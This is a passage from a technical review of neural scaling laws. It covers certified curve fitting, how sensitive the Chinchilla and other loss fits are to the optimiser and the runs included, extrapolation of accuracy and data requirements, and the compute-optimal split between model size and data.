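| Whole box, r from 0.7 to 0.9 | 3.10 to 3.30 | 2.62 to 3.13 | 2.28 to 2.98 |
| r from 0.7 to 0.8 | 3.10 to 3.30 | 2.62 to 2.96 | 2.28 to 2.69 |
| r from 0.8 to 0.9 | 3.10 to 3.30 | 2.78 to 3.13 | 2.52 to 2.98 |

Every observed loss lies inside the range predicted for the whole box, so the box might contain a perfect fit. The algorithm therefore cannot discard the box and splits it in two across its widest side, r.

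Every curve in the half with r above 0.8 overshoots the run at 10 units by at least 3.6 per cent and the run at 100 units by at least 7.1 per cent. Applying the Huber function to these minimum errors gives a lower bound on the fitting error of any curve in that half. The bound is more than eight times the error of the offset law with a floor of 1.5, so the algorithm discards the half without trying any curve in it.

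The half with r below 0.8 correctly survives, because it contains the law with a floor of 1.5 (A is 1.68 and r is 0.71). The algorithm then splits this half and its pieces. The bounds are loose at first because the constants that best match one run may not best match another, so a box can survive even though no curve in it fits well. This slack disappears as the boxes shrink.

To find the best fit, the algorithm repeatedly splits the surviving box with the lowest bound and records the best curve it has tested so far. It stops when that curve's error is within a chosen margin of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes, since no untested curve can then be better by more than the margin. Mlodozeniec and Frei certified the 0.02 per cent this way.

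To find the top of the spread, the algorithm takes the boxes in order of their highest forecast loss at the target scale. The forecast rises with every constant, so each box's highest forecast is at its top corner. For the box with r between 0.7 and 0.8, forecasts at 100,000 units range from 1.77 to 2.16. The algorithm discards boxes whose error bound exceeds the tolerance and splits those it cannot yet classify. The search ends at the first box that lies wholly within the tolerance, give or take a small slack, and the forecast at that box's top corner is the upper end of the spread. A mirror-image search finds the lower end.

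The certificates hold only within the outer box where the search begins, so that box has to be generous. They can also take a lot of computation. In the worst case, halving the margin multiplies the number of splits by 8 for a form with three constants and by 32 for a form with five. For the synthetic ladder, certifying each end of the range at each scale took less than a minute. For the five-constant additive form, certifying a spread at the tolerances that matter would have taken more computation than Mlodozeniec and Frei had available.

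### Four real ladders

They nevertheless studied the additive form on four real ladders, using certified bounds for one result and an ordinary search for the other.

| Ladder | Runs fitted | Compute of the runs (operations) | Source of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 123, at nine compute budgets | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 | read off published figures |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 133, at ten compute budgets | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 | read off published figures |
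| Delphi (the open Marin project) | 81, at seven compute budgets | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 | published suite of runs |
| Apple DCLM | 149, at about 10 to 160 tokens per parameter | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | published suite of runs |

The Delphi suite has seven larger runs as well, which they left out of the fit.

The additive form predicts loss from model size (N) and training tokens (D) as separate inputs, so comparing it in terms of compute requires a rule linking the two. Mlodozeniec and Frei use D = 20N, the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter that Chinchilla made popular. Compute (C) is about 6ND, which becomes 120N² under this rule, so each value of C corresponds to exactly one model size. For example, at 300 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 run, the model has about 158 billion parameters and trains on 3.2 trillion tokens.

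On each ladder they ran the standard fitting procedure from 3,125 starting points (five values for each of the five constants), a setup close to Hoffmann and colleagues'. They then searched for other constants that fit the runs at least as well but predicted the highest or lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest run. The two extreme curves for each ladder differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss.

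These ranges come from a local optimiser started from 20 points, which does not guarantee finding the widest range. A better search could only widen them, so the true ranges are at least this wide for the tolerance used.

The tolerance is whatever error the standard procedure happened to reach. Certified bounds from branch and bound showed that this error exceeded the minimum by between 2 and 180 per cent, depending on the ladder. Where the excess was large, part of the range reflects bad optimisation and would disappear with a better fit. A denser grid of starting points generally narrowed the ranges, though not reliably. On Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

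Nobody can say exactly how much of the 14-fold to 146-fold range would remain under a tolerance based on noise, because σ cannot be measured directly from single runs at each size. Mlodozeniec and Frei add that the loss of a single run and the average loss over several seeds may not follow the same scaling law.

### When the optimiser chooses the answer

Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit of the Chinchilla law came from an optimiser that stopped early, yet on a plot of the errors it is hard to tell apart from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. For a run at the ladder's largest budget, with 20 tokens per parameter, the original constants predict a loss of 2.204 and the new ones 2.219, a difference of 0.7 per cent. At 300 times that budget they predict 1.907 and 1.962, and according to the refit, reaching 1.907 would take about 15 times more compute.

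With 240 runs, however, a formal test can separate the two. Besiroglu and colleagues treated the Huber error as if it came from a probability distribution and ran a likelihood-ratio test. The original constants scored 84 worse than the refit, and the limit for a tie is 11.1. A laboratory using a tolerance rule would have discarded the original fit and left that fit's forecast out of the spread.

Rounding caused an even larger error. The paper's text gives the data exponent as 0.28, but comments in its source file give the unrounded value, 0.2849. At 10^11 tokens, the rounding increases the data term by about 13 per cent and adds roughly 0.04 to the predicted loss. Anyone who forecast with the printed constants used a curve that misses most of the runs it was meant to fit.

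The early stop also made the constants look more certain than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which refits the formula to many random resamples of the runs and measures how much the constants vary. They reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times the original width. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required around 600,000 runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had a little over 400. On each resample the original optimiser had stopped almost where it started, so the constants hardly varied. A narrow interval is evidence of a well-determined law only if the optimiser has converged.

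The fit also depends on which runs are included. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that had very little data for their model size and losses up to 70 per cent higher than those of comparable models. Including them raises the fitted floor from 1.82 to 1.89 and the data exponent from 0.37 to 0.45. It also multiplies B, the constant in front of the data term, by six, and the standard error of this new estimate is nearly five times the estimate itself.

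To test the fitting procedure more broadly, Li and colleagues refitted the additive form to three sets of runs, changing one choice at a time. They used the recovered Chinchilla data, the runs from *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, and runs of their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

The fitted constants clearly depended on where the optimiser started. On the Chinchilla data, an optimiser that started from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants barely moved from them, although a full grid of 4,500 starting points found constants with a lower error. When the researchers who ran this test fitted their own models, the full grid produced the law furthest from the published one. They conclude that most optimisers in use can move the constants only a little from their starting values, and they recommend a dense grid of starting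 points. A researcher who starts from a famous law's constants is therefore quite likely to appear to confirm that law, even if other constants fit better.

Li and colleagues also changed the objective, the measure of error that the optimiser minimises, between Huber, squared and absolute errors. This affected the fitted laws less than most of the other choices they varied, but the amounts of data the laws recommended for a given compute budget still differed widely. Different optimisers often gave similar results, and Li and colleagues found no pattern in the cases where they did not. Of the 51 papers in their survey, 23 do not describe how they fitted their curves, so a reader cannot check which of these choices affected the result.

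The choice of objective also affects which fits count as tied, since a curve can be within tolerance on one measure of error and outside it on another. Mlodozeniec and Frei consider the right objective an open question, though in their experience minimizing errors in the logarithm of the loss gives better extrapolations than minimizing errors in the loss itself.

Some conclusions that depend on the fit are less fragile. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in various ways and confirmed its recommended division of compute between model size and data. Two sets of constants can give the same division but predict different losses for the resulting model.

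### When the form itself is in doubt

The prediction range that Mlodozeniec and Frei certified for their synthetic ladder does not contain the true loss. At 3 × 10^23 operations, the broken law that generated the points gives a loss of about 0.045, while the lowest forecast from any offset law within 1 per cent of the best is 0.120. The certificate is correct, but it covers only offset laws, and the points did not come from one.

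In this case, a tolerance based on noise would have rejected both offset laws with the 75-fold gap as inconsistent with the runs, although they fit about equally well. The minimum fitting error implies that even the best offset law misses the ten points by about 6 per cent on average, while noise of 2 per cent would produce an average miss of about 1.6 per cent. S is therefore at least 87, against a limit of 18.3. A tolerance such as "within 1 per cent of the minimum" cannot detect the poor fit, because it only compares fits with the best fit of the same form.

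The noise test can reject a wrong formula only if that formula already fits the observed runs poorly. The only protection against a formula that fits those runs but fails at larger scale is to add more formulas to the list, and the spread of predictions then grows with each one that passes.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a single form leaves out. For each of several forms, the researchers drew many sets of constants in proportion to how plausible the observed points made them, and used these draws to forecast the later points probabilistically. They also trained a neural network on 1.6 million invented curves, some smooth, some with breaks, and some that rise for a while before falling again. Given the first part of a real curve, the network gives a probability distribution for the rest without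 being restricted to one form.

Each method's score is the average logarithm of the probability density it gave to the points that came next, so higher is better. On image, translation and language curves from earlier work, the scores differed moderately. For the language tasks, the offset form scored 1.6, the broken form 2.5 and the network 2.8. On 16 curves with double descent, the offset form scored −10.8, the broken form 1.25 and the network 2.6. The offset form's forecasts were confident but wrong, because no choice of constants lets its curve rise.

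No single form extrapolated best on every dataset. Among the five forms Lee and colleagues fitted by ordinary means, the broken power law had the smallest average extrapolation error on both the image tasks and the language tasks. But on 192 curves from a larger collection of language-model results, it had the largest. Its typical error in the logarithm of the result was 0.100, compared with 0.055 for the offset form and 0.073 for the pure power law. A researcher who chose the broken law because it did best on the first two sets would have done worse on the third than with the pure power law, the simplest formula.

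The network does not require choosing a single form, but its forecasts depend on the curves its makers invented. When a training curve was falling at the end of the observations, Lee and colleagues never let a new break appear afterwards, because they judged that allowing for unforeseeable breaks would make the forecasts uselessly wide. Any list of forms has the same limit, since the spread covers only the continuations that the researcher thought of and was willing to include, and these usually leave out a break beyond the largest run.

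## Predicting accuracy and the amount of data needed

Loss matters mainly to the people who train models. Users want to know how accurate a model will be, and accuracy is harder to extrapolate than loss.

Accuracy is hard to predict partly because its curve starts flat. On a test with four options per question, a model that has learned nothing relevant scores about 25 per cent, and so does one that has learned a little but not enough to pick the right option. If all the small runs on a ladder score at this chance level, their scores cannot be used to predict where the rise will begin.

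Researchers also have to estimate the ceiling on accuracy, which may be below 100 per cent because some tests contain questions with wrong or ambiguous reference answers. They have less evidence for it than for the floor of a loss curve. An offset power law for loss flattens throughout, so even small runs give some information about the floor. On a logistic curve for accuracy, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute grows until the model is halfway from chance to the ceiling, so runs below that point show no flattening.

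### Three ceilings for the same runs

In an invented example, three training runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and score 2.9, 7.6 and 18.2 per cent on a test where guessing scores nothing. The scores come from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent and a midpoint of about 3,200 units. On this curve, the odds of a right answer grow 2.7-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who does not know the true curve could assume a lower ceiling and fit the midpoint and steepness by least squares. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on the true curve and on two such fits.

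| Ceiling | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (true) | 2.9 | 7.6 | 18.2 | 38 | 62 | 82 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 34 | 48 | 55 |
| 40% | 2.7 | 7.8 | 18.2 | 30 | 36 | 39 |

On the three observed runs, the fit with a ceiling of 60 per cent is wrong by about 0.1 points at most, and the fit with a ceiling of 40 per cent by less than 0.3. An ordinary test could not detect errors this small. With 1,000 questions, a score of 7.6 per cent has a standard error of 0.8 points, and reducing that to 0.1 would take about 70,000 questions. But at 1,000 times the largest run, the true curve gives 82 per cent, while the fits with ceilings of 60 and 40 per cent give 55 and 39. Reaching 50 per cent accuracy takes 3,200 units of compute on the true curve and about 17,000 on the curve with a ceiling of 60 per cent. The curve with a ceiling of 40 per cent never reaches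 it.

The curves with lower ceilings have earlier midpoints, at about 580 units for the 60 per cent ceiling and 140 for the 40 per cent ceiling. One more run at 1,000 units, past both midpoints, would be enough to easily distinguish a 40 per cent ceiling from a 100 per cent one, since the forecasts there differ by 8 points and the standard error with 1,000 questions is 1.5 points. The upper two curves, which differ by 4 points, would still be hard to tell apart.

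### How much data a target score takes

Companies that build vision systems face the same problem with data, because they have to pay people to collect and label images. At 15 to 40 seconds per object, labelling 100,000 driving scenes with ten cars each would take 170 to 460 days of continuous work. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) studied how well a researcher with a small dataset can estimate how much data is needed to reach a target score. They compared four formulas that predict the score from the number of training images, n, each with three constants (a, b and c).

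| Form | Score out of 100 | Levels off? |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | a × n^b + c | no |
| Logarithmic | a × log(n + b) + c | no |
| Arctan | (200/π) × arctan(a × πn/2 + b) + c | yes |
| Algebraic root | 100n / (1 + (a × n)^b)^(1/b) + c | yes |

(The power law would level off too if b were negative, but Mahmood and colleagues treat it as unbounded.)

They tested the forms on seven tasks: classifying images in CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet, detecting objects in PASCAL VOC photographs and nuScenes driving scenes, and labelling regions of images in BDD100K and nuScenes. For each task they trained a fixed type of model on a series of small subsets that together made up 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the data (20, 30 or 50 for VOC). They fitted each form to the resulting scores, then used it to forecast scores for larger subsets, up to the whole dataset. The next table gives the root mean square error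 of some of these forecasts, in points.

| Task and share of data used | Power law | Arctan | Logarithmic | Algebraic root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 10% | 39.0 | 8.0 | 32.3 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet, 10% | 23.9 | 3.2 | 17.2 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet, 50% | 5.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| nuScenes object detection, 10% | 6.6 | 13.4 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

Errors were mostly large when extrapolating from a tenth of the data and much smaller when extrapolating from half. A formula with no upper limit can also predict impossible scores. In a further test on CIFAR100 with a deeper network, the power law's average error was 276 points on a scale that ends at 100. Over all 21 combinations of task and starting share of the data, arctan had the lowest error in 14 and the power law in only one.

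The choice of formula could lead a researcher to pay for far more data than needed. A classifier needs about 900,000 ImageNet images to reach 67 per cent accuracy. Researchers estimate this number by reading the fitted curve backwards, from the target score to the amount of data. Arctan, fitted to the first 125,000 images, gave about 4.5 million, although its accuracy forecasts were off by only about 3 points. The other three forms had much larger accuracy errors but gave roughly the right number for this target. Across all the targets tried, arctan's estimates were up to five times too high on CIFAR100, ImageNet and VOC, and more than ten times too high on nuScenes segmentation. When Mahmood and colleagues allowed only one round of data collection, the other three forms usually underestimated the data needed on every task except VOC.

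Arctan tends to be too pessimistic because its curve often levels off too early. It was one of the two most pessimistic forms in 19 of the 21 comparisons, and the power law never was. Where a curve is nearly flat, an error of a few points in accuracy corresponds to a huge error in the amount of data, as happens with compute near the floor of a loss curve. Starting from 600,000 ImageNet images, all four forms predicted accuracy at 900,000 images with errors of 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the data needed to reach 67 per cent accuracy were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images.

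The same reversal can occur in the invented example. Suppose the true curve has a ceiling of 60 per cent. Over the three larger runs, the curve with a ceiling of 40 per cent has a root mean square error of 12 points and the curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent has one of 18, so the curve with the lower ceiling ranks better by error. A researcher who needs an accuracy of 45 per cent would conclude from it that no amount of compute is enough. The curve with the higher ceiling gives a requirement of 2,000 units, about a third of the true 5,900, but the researcher can train a run of that size, see it fall short and refit with a much better ladder.

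Root mean square error ignores whether a forecast is too high or too low, although the consequences differ. Mahmood and colleagues also used a signed measure, the average logarithm of the ratio of the forecast score to the true one, which changed the ranking. They counted the smallest positive value as best, since it means slight optimism. By this standard the power law came first 4 times, arctan and the logarithm 7 times each, and the algebraic root 8 times, including ties. No form stood out, and they concluded that regression error alone cannot identify a good policy for collecting data.

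### Collecting in rounds

They then simulated data collection. In each round, a simulated developer fits a form, collects the amount of data it indicates, measures the new score, and refits if the target is still out of reach. If an estimate is too low, the developer can collect more in another round, but money spent on unneeded images can't be recovered. On ImageNet, starting from 10 per cent of the data, a developer using the power law had only 43 per cent of the required data after one round, at the target score where it fell furthest short. After five rounds, that minimum had risen to 85 per cent.

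To close the remaining gap, Mahmood and colleagues raised the target slightly before using the fitted curve to estimate how much data was needed. They chose the smallest correction that let a form meet every target on CIFAR10, then applied it to the other tasks. With this correction and five rounds of data collection, the three optimistic forms led to collecting between about 1 and 2.5 times the data needed. The correction did not make estimates from a single round reliable. On nuScenes segmentation, it raised the power law's smallest estimate from 58 per cent of the data needed to about 25 times that amount.

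For a developer with only one round of data collection left, they suggest fitting several forms and using the lowest and highest estimates as bounds. With eight forms, the bounds contained the true requirement more than 80 per cent of the time on the image classification tasks. On nuScenes object detection, with the forms fitted to a tenth of the data, the bounds contained it 88 per cent of the time, but they ranged from 0.56 to 31 times the requirement. An interval that wide is not much use for setting a budget, though its lower end is a sensible amount of data to buy first.

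Mahmood and colleagues ran these simulations on existing datasets. They drew straight lines between the scores they had measured and treated the resulting curve as the truth. They also kept the model and the way of sampling images fixed, but a real developer often changes the model between rounds, which would change the curve.

### A curve with two regimes

Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, extrapolated from even less data, typically five images per class. They fine-tuned models that had been pretrained on a large general dataset. When such a model's error rate is plotted against the amount of fine-tuning data, n, on log-log axes, the line curves at first and then straightens, so a power law fitted to the curved part has the wrong slope for the straight part. Their piecewise power law is a quadratic in log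 n up to a switching point N and a straight line beyond it. The two pieces must meet with the same height and slope, which leaves four constants to fit, including N.

Five small runs barely constrain N, because many values fit them equally well. Jain and colleagues therefore estimated it from other datasets, by training a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on learning curves whose best switching point they already knew, leaving out the dataset under test. The average error in forecast accuracy fell from 9.2 points with the power law to 5.8 on 16 classification datasets, and from 3.6 to 2.4 on 10 object detection datasets. With the best N chosen in hindsight, the errors would have been 3.8 and 2.0, so part of the remaining error came from not knowing where the curve would straighten.

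Arctan did worse than the power law here, with an average error of 9.3 points against 6.2. The results differ most from the earlier ones on CIFAR10, where Jain and colleagues used the same type of network and the same shares of data as Mahmood and colleagues. The earlier errors were 39.0 points for the power law and 8.0 for arctan. The new errors were 0.9 for the power law, 2.9 for arctan and 0.3 for the piecewise law. Jain and colleagues warn that the subsets and the training recipe differed, so the numbers may not be comparable. But if a change of recipe can reverse which of two forms predicts better on one dataset, researchers have little reason to assume that the best form in someone else's experiments will be the best in their own.

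Better accuracy forecasts did not always give better data estimates in this work either. On a dataset of cassava leaves, the piecewise law had the smaller accuracy error (6.9 points against 9.2), yet in a single round it over-estimated the data needed by an average of 89 times the true amount, against 1.7 times for the power law. The results varied enormously between random seeds. The same mismatch appeared on datasets of aircraft and cars. To reduce the over-estimates, Jain and colleagues limited each round to the amount of data at which the fit's uncertainty (three standard deviations) stayed within 5 points of accuracy. With up to five such rounds, the excess on the cassava data fell to half the true amount, and the method beat the power law on 13 of the 16 classification datasets and 9 of the 10 detection datasets.

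The headline reductions in over-estimation, 76 per cent on classification and 91 per cent on detection, cover only the datasets where the power law over-estimated less than tenfold. Leaving out its worst over-estimates probably makes the power law look better in the comparison.

### Which form usually wins

Researchers were comparing formulas for learning curves long before deep learning. Viering and Loog list 14 forms that have been fitted to these curves, and the offset power law often performs well. It extrapolated best in a comparison using decision trees and logistic regression on fairly large datasets, and it was also best in a study of machine translation. Frey and Fisher found that even a power law without an offset was the best of their candidates for decision trees on 12 of 14 datasets.

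The offset power law does not always do best. In one study of decision trees on 121 datasets, 86 learning curves were fitted well by at least one candidate formula. An exponential that decays to a constant had the lowest error on 64 of these, and the offset power law on only 13. But the study measured error only on the points used for fitting, so it does not show that the exponential would have forecast better. In another study the logarithm did best, but the offset power law was not among the candidates. Viering and Loog also distrust the logarithm because it rises without limit. Most performance measures have an upper limit, so the logarithm's error must eventually become arbitrarily large.

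In the largest study reviewed, several formulas with four constants did about equally well on the bigger datasets, and two that were not power laws did better than the rest once there were enough points to fit. More constants help when there is enough data to determine them. Jain and his co-workers had five runs per class size, and their power-law forecasts were usually as good or better when they dropped the formula's single offset.

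Theory gives a reason to expect no overall winner. Consider a classifier that gives each new example the label of the nearest training example. If the two classes are equally common and far apart, it errs only when all n training examples came from the other class, so its error rate is 2^(−n), which is exponential. If the classes overlap in a simple way (a single feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose value is also the probability of one of the labels), the error is

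1/3 + (3n + 5) / [2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)].

For large n this falls towards a floor of one third, and the amount above the floor shrinks as 3/(2n²), so the curve is an offset power law. The learning method is the same in both cases, but the shape of the curve depends on the problem.

Viering and Loog complain that early papers reporting power laws for deep networks mostly did not test any other formula. It is also useful to ask whether recent papers on language models tested alternatives.

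### Accuracy laws for language models

Three recent studies fit accuracy or pass rates for language models directly, and they differ most in what they assume about the ceiling.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters, and measured them on twelve benchmarks. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they use the formula

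−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy. It is a pure power law for the negative logarithm of accuracy, and has only two constants. Accuracy itself then traces an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 per cent as compute grows. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that chance becomes zero, using the average score of ten tiny models as the chance level. They also leave out runs that score less than 5 points above chance, because these are noisy and disturb the fit.

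The formula has no constant for the ceiling because Krajewski and colleagues assume that unlimited compute would give a perfect score, though they offer a version with a lower ceiling in an appendix. Formulas with the same ceiling can still give different forecasts. Fitted to the three scores in the invented example, the Krajewski formula gives 2.8, 8.3 and 17.7 per cent, all within a standard error of the observed scores if the test has 1,000 questions. It forecasts 30, 43 and 56 per cent for the larger runs, while the logistic curve with the same ceiling of 100 per cent forecasts 38, 62 and 82. At 100,000 units, the Krajewski forecast is almost level with that of the logistic curve whose ceiling is 60 per cent, because the Krajewski formula approaches its own ceiling more slowly.

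They fitted their formula and a rival, a broken power law with one break, to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations, then forecast the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 points for their formula and 2.5 for the broken law, and each was better on six of the twelve benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error was 5.6 points for their formula and 8.1 for the broken law. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the errors were 2.6 and 0.4. Neither formula was clearly better, and a range of less than tenfold is too short to expect a clear difference. In the invented example, the forecasts from all four curves are still within 8 points of each other at ten times the largest run.

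A second comparison included the older two-stage method, which forecasts a loss from compute and then converts the loss into accuracy with a straight line or a logistic curve. Its average errors were 4.4 points with the line and 4.7 with the curve, compared with 1.5 for the direct two-constant power law and 2.0 for the broken law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage method's larger errors to first-stage errors that the second stage amplifies. The broken law fitted the smaller runs more closely than the direct power law did, with an error of 0.7 points against 1.1, but its forecasts were less accurate.

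Their results hold for one recipe. When they trained on general web text alone, accuracy on code and mathematics stayed near chance. They say extrapolation becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task, and they give no calibrated intervals for their forecasts.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, looked at tests where the model has to write out an answer. They measured the pass rate at k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The models were the public Pythia family, with checkpoints that span about five orders of magnitude of compute. Their formula is

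−log(pass rate) = E + A / C^α,

with separate constants for each k. It is the formula above with a floor added, and a floor of E on the left-hand side is a ceiling of e^(−E) on the pass rate.

The fitted ceiling depends on the number of attempts per problem, k, and on the formula, two choices that have little to do with the model. At the smallest k, E is about 2 on GSM8K, so the ceiling is about 13.5 per cent. At around a hundred attempts, E is practically zero and the ceiling is 100 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced compute with separate terms for model size and data, E at the smallest k rose to 3.87, which lowers the ceiling to about 2 per cent. This second formula fits the same checkpoints more closely. Neither the 13.5 nor the 2 per cent ceiling is a limit of GSM8K itself, since the errors that Krajewski and colleagues report imply that their larger models, whose training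 data included worked mathematics, solved more than half of its problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how far the formula extrapolates by repeatedly fitting it to checkpoints trained with less compute and forecasting the one trained with the most, about 2 × 10^22 operations. The forecasts were reliable only if the largest checkpoint in the fit was within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, or about 30 when k was 10,000. With less compute than this, the constants varied from fit to fit. Even within that range, the error for small and moderate k settled at about 10 per cent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate.

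They compared three inputs: compute, model size together with data, and the probability that the model assigns to a reference solution. All three gave similar forecasts of the largest model's pass rates. On GSM8K, the law based on reference solutions had the most stable constants, which hardly changed when the fit used only models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target. But predicting a larger model's pass rate with this law requires that model's probability, which must be measured on the model itself or forecast. All three laws are offset power laws, so the comparison tested different inputs and not different formulas. Nobody tried a logistic curve or a broken power law on these pass rates.

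Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the accuracy a developer can expect from a given budget for pretraining (the initial training on raw text), once others have fine-tuned the model in the usual ways. They collected scores on six benchmarks for thousands of public models and fitted the 98th percentile of accuracy at each level of compute, rather than the maximum, because a single odd model can set the maximum. For example, one fine-tuned version of a small Llama model scored 83 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best version of the same model scored 36 per cent.

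They use a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, with a fitted lower level and ceiling. They compared it with a constant that ignores compute, a staircase of constants, and a flexible spline that can only rise. In each test, they fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them on models from the next, where 98 per cent of scores should fall below the curve. The average miss was 2.2 percentage points for the logistic curve, 2.4 for the spline, 2.8 for the staircase and 3.6 for the constant. The differences are small, and even the constant does not do very badly.

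The test covers a change of date but not of scale. Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only at compute levels common to both periods, to avoid extrapolating. The result supports using the curve to plan a run of a familiar size. It does not show whether a logistic curve would predict better than another form at ten times the largest budget, and none of the rival forms was a power law.

The frontier was stable from one period to the next on four of the six benchmarks, but it kept rising on the hardest MATH problems. In a separate fit that includes the release date, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the accuracy of the best 13-billion-parameter models on those problems rose from 3 to 94 per cent over the period their data cover. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, they estimate a rise from 15 to 52 per cent. Most of that change happened at a fixed model size, so a ceiling fitted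 to the earliest models would have reflected how people trained and fine-tuned models at the time.

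## Predicting the best split between model size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a larger model and more training data. Scaling laws predict the best division as well as the resulting loss, and formulas that fit the same training runs about equally well can give very different answers.

### Deriving the best split

The budget is C = 6ND, so choosing N fixes D at C/(6N). A model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. Putting this value of D into the additive form gives the loss as a function of N alone:

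L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the model-size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative is zero:

−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple balance:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the best split, making the model 1 per cent larger would lower the loss by the same amount as adding 1 per cent more data. At any other split, the developer could lower the loss by moving compute from one to the other.

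Solving the balance for N gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β.

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Since D is C/(6N), it grows as C^(α/(α+β)), and dividing the two gives the trend in tokens per parameter:

D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β)).

If α equals β, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale, so 1,000 times the compute means about 32 times the parameters and 32 times the tokens. If α is larger, the error from model size shrinks faster than the error from data, so more of any extra compute should go to data and the ratio rises. If β is larger, the ratio falls. The floor E does not appear in this calculation, but it still affects the result by changing the fitted exponents.

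The exponent of the trend depends on the difference between α and β, which are similar, so small errors in either can change its sign. Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted an α of 0.34 and a β of about 0.285 to the Chinchilla runs, so the ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^0.09. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) refits the additive form to 217 of those runs. It reports an α of 0.352 and a β of 0.443 when minimising errors in the logarithm of the loss, and 0.351 and 0.459 when minimising errors in the loss itself. The ratio then falls, as C^(−0.11) or C^(−0.13). If the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter at one scale, the original constants predict about 36 at 1,000 times the compute, and the refits predict 8 or 9.

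The constants A and B also set the level of the ratio, which is proportional to (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)). With exponents near 0.3, the outer power is a little over 3, so a 20 per cent error in B/A alone changes the recommended ratio by a factor of about 1.8.

### The same formula with different constants

In the coupled form, the loss is E plus the k-th power of the sum of the model-size and data terms. Since k is positive, the loss rises with the sum, so the same split minimises both. The formula for the best split is therefore unchanged and contains neither k nor E. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, prove more generally that applying any increasing function to the sum leaves the growth exponent of the best model size constant.

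If the model-size or data term is a mixture of several power laws, the exponent of the best split changes with compute, because terms with different exponents dominate at different scales. Fitting a straight line to the best ratio on a log-log plot therefore assumes a particular form for the scaling law.

The two forms share a formula but have different fitted constants. The table uses exponents that Videau and colleagues fitted to the Farseer runs and to their own grid, SK-Grid. The rows marked "cheap edges" come from fits to only the smallest models and the shortest training lengths. Those runs took about a tenth of the compute on Farseer and a fifth on SK-Grid. The last column follows from the rounded exponents.

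| Runs | Form | α | β | Best D/N changes as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full grid | Additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | C^0.06 |
| Farseer, full grid | Coupled | 0.32 | 0.39 | C^(−0.10) |
| Farseer, cheap edges | Additive | 0.39 | 0.24 | C^0.24 |
| Farseer, cheap edges | Coupled | 0.32 | 0.33 | C^(−0.02) |
| SK-Grid, full grid | Additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | C^0.05 |
| SK-Grid, full grid | Coupled | 0.73 | 0.63 | C^0.07 |
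| SK-Grid, cheap edges | Additive | 0.52 | 0.36 | C^0.18 |
| SK-Grid, cheap edges | Coupled | 0.77 | 0.63 | C^0.10 |

On the full Farseer grid, α − β is 0.03 in the additive fit and −0.07 in the coupled one. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the additive fit therefore predicts that the best ratio grows by half, while the coupled fit predicts that it halves. The choice of runs matters about as much. Fitting the additive form to the low-compute edges instead of the full grid quadruples its exponent for how the best ratio changes with compute.

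### What the Farseer runs imply at 2 × 10^25 operations

Videau and colleagues extrapolated both fits to 2 × 10^25 operations, a typical amount of training compute for large commercial models. In these fits, the best ratio of tokens to parameters scales with compute C as C^0.03 under the additive form and C^(−0.11) under the coupled form. At 2 × 10^25 operations, the additive fit predicts a best ratio of about 380, and the coupled fit predicts one between 20 and 40. With that much compute, a ratio of 380 corresponds to a model of about 94 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, and a ratio of 30 to about 330 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

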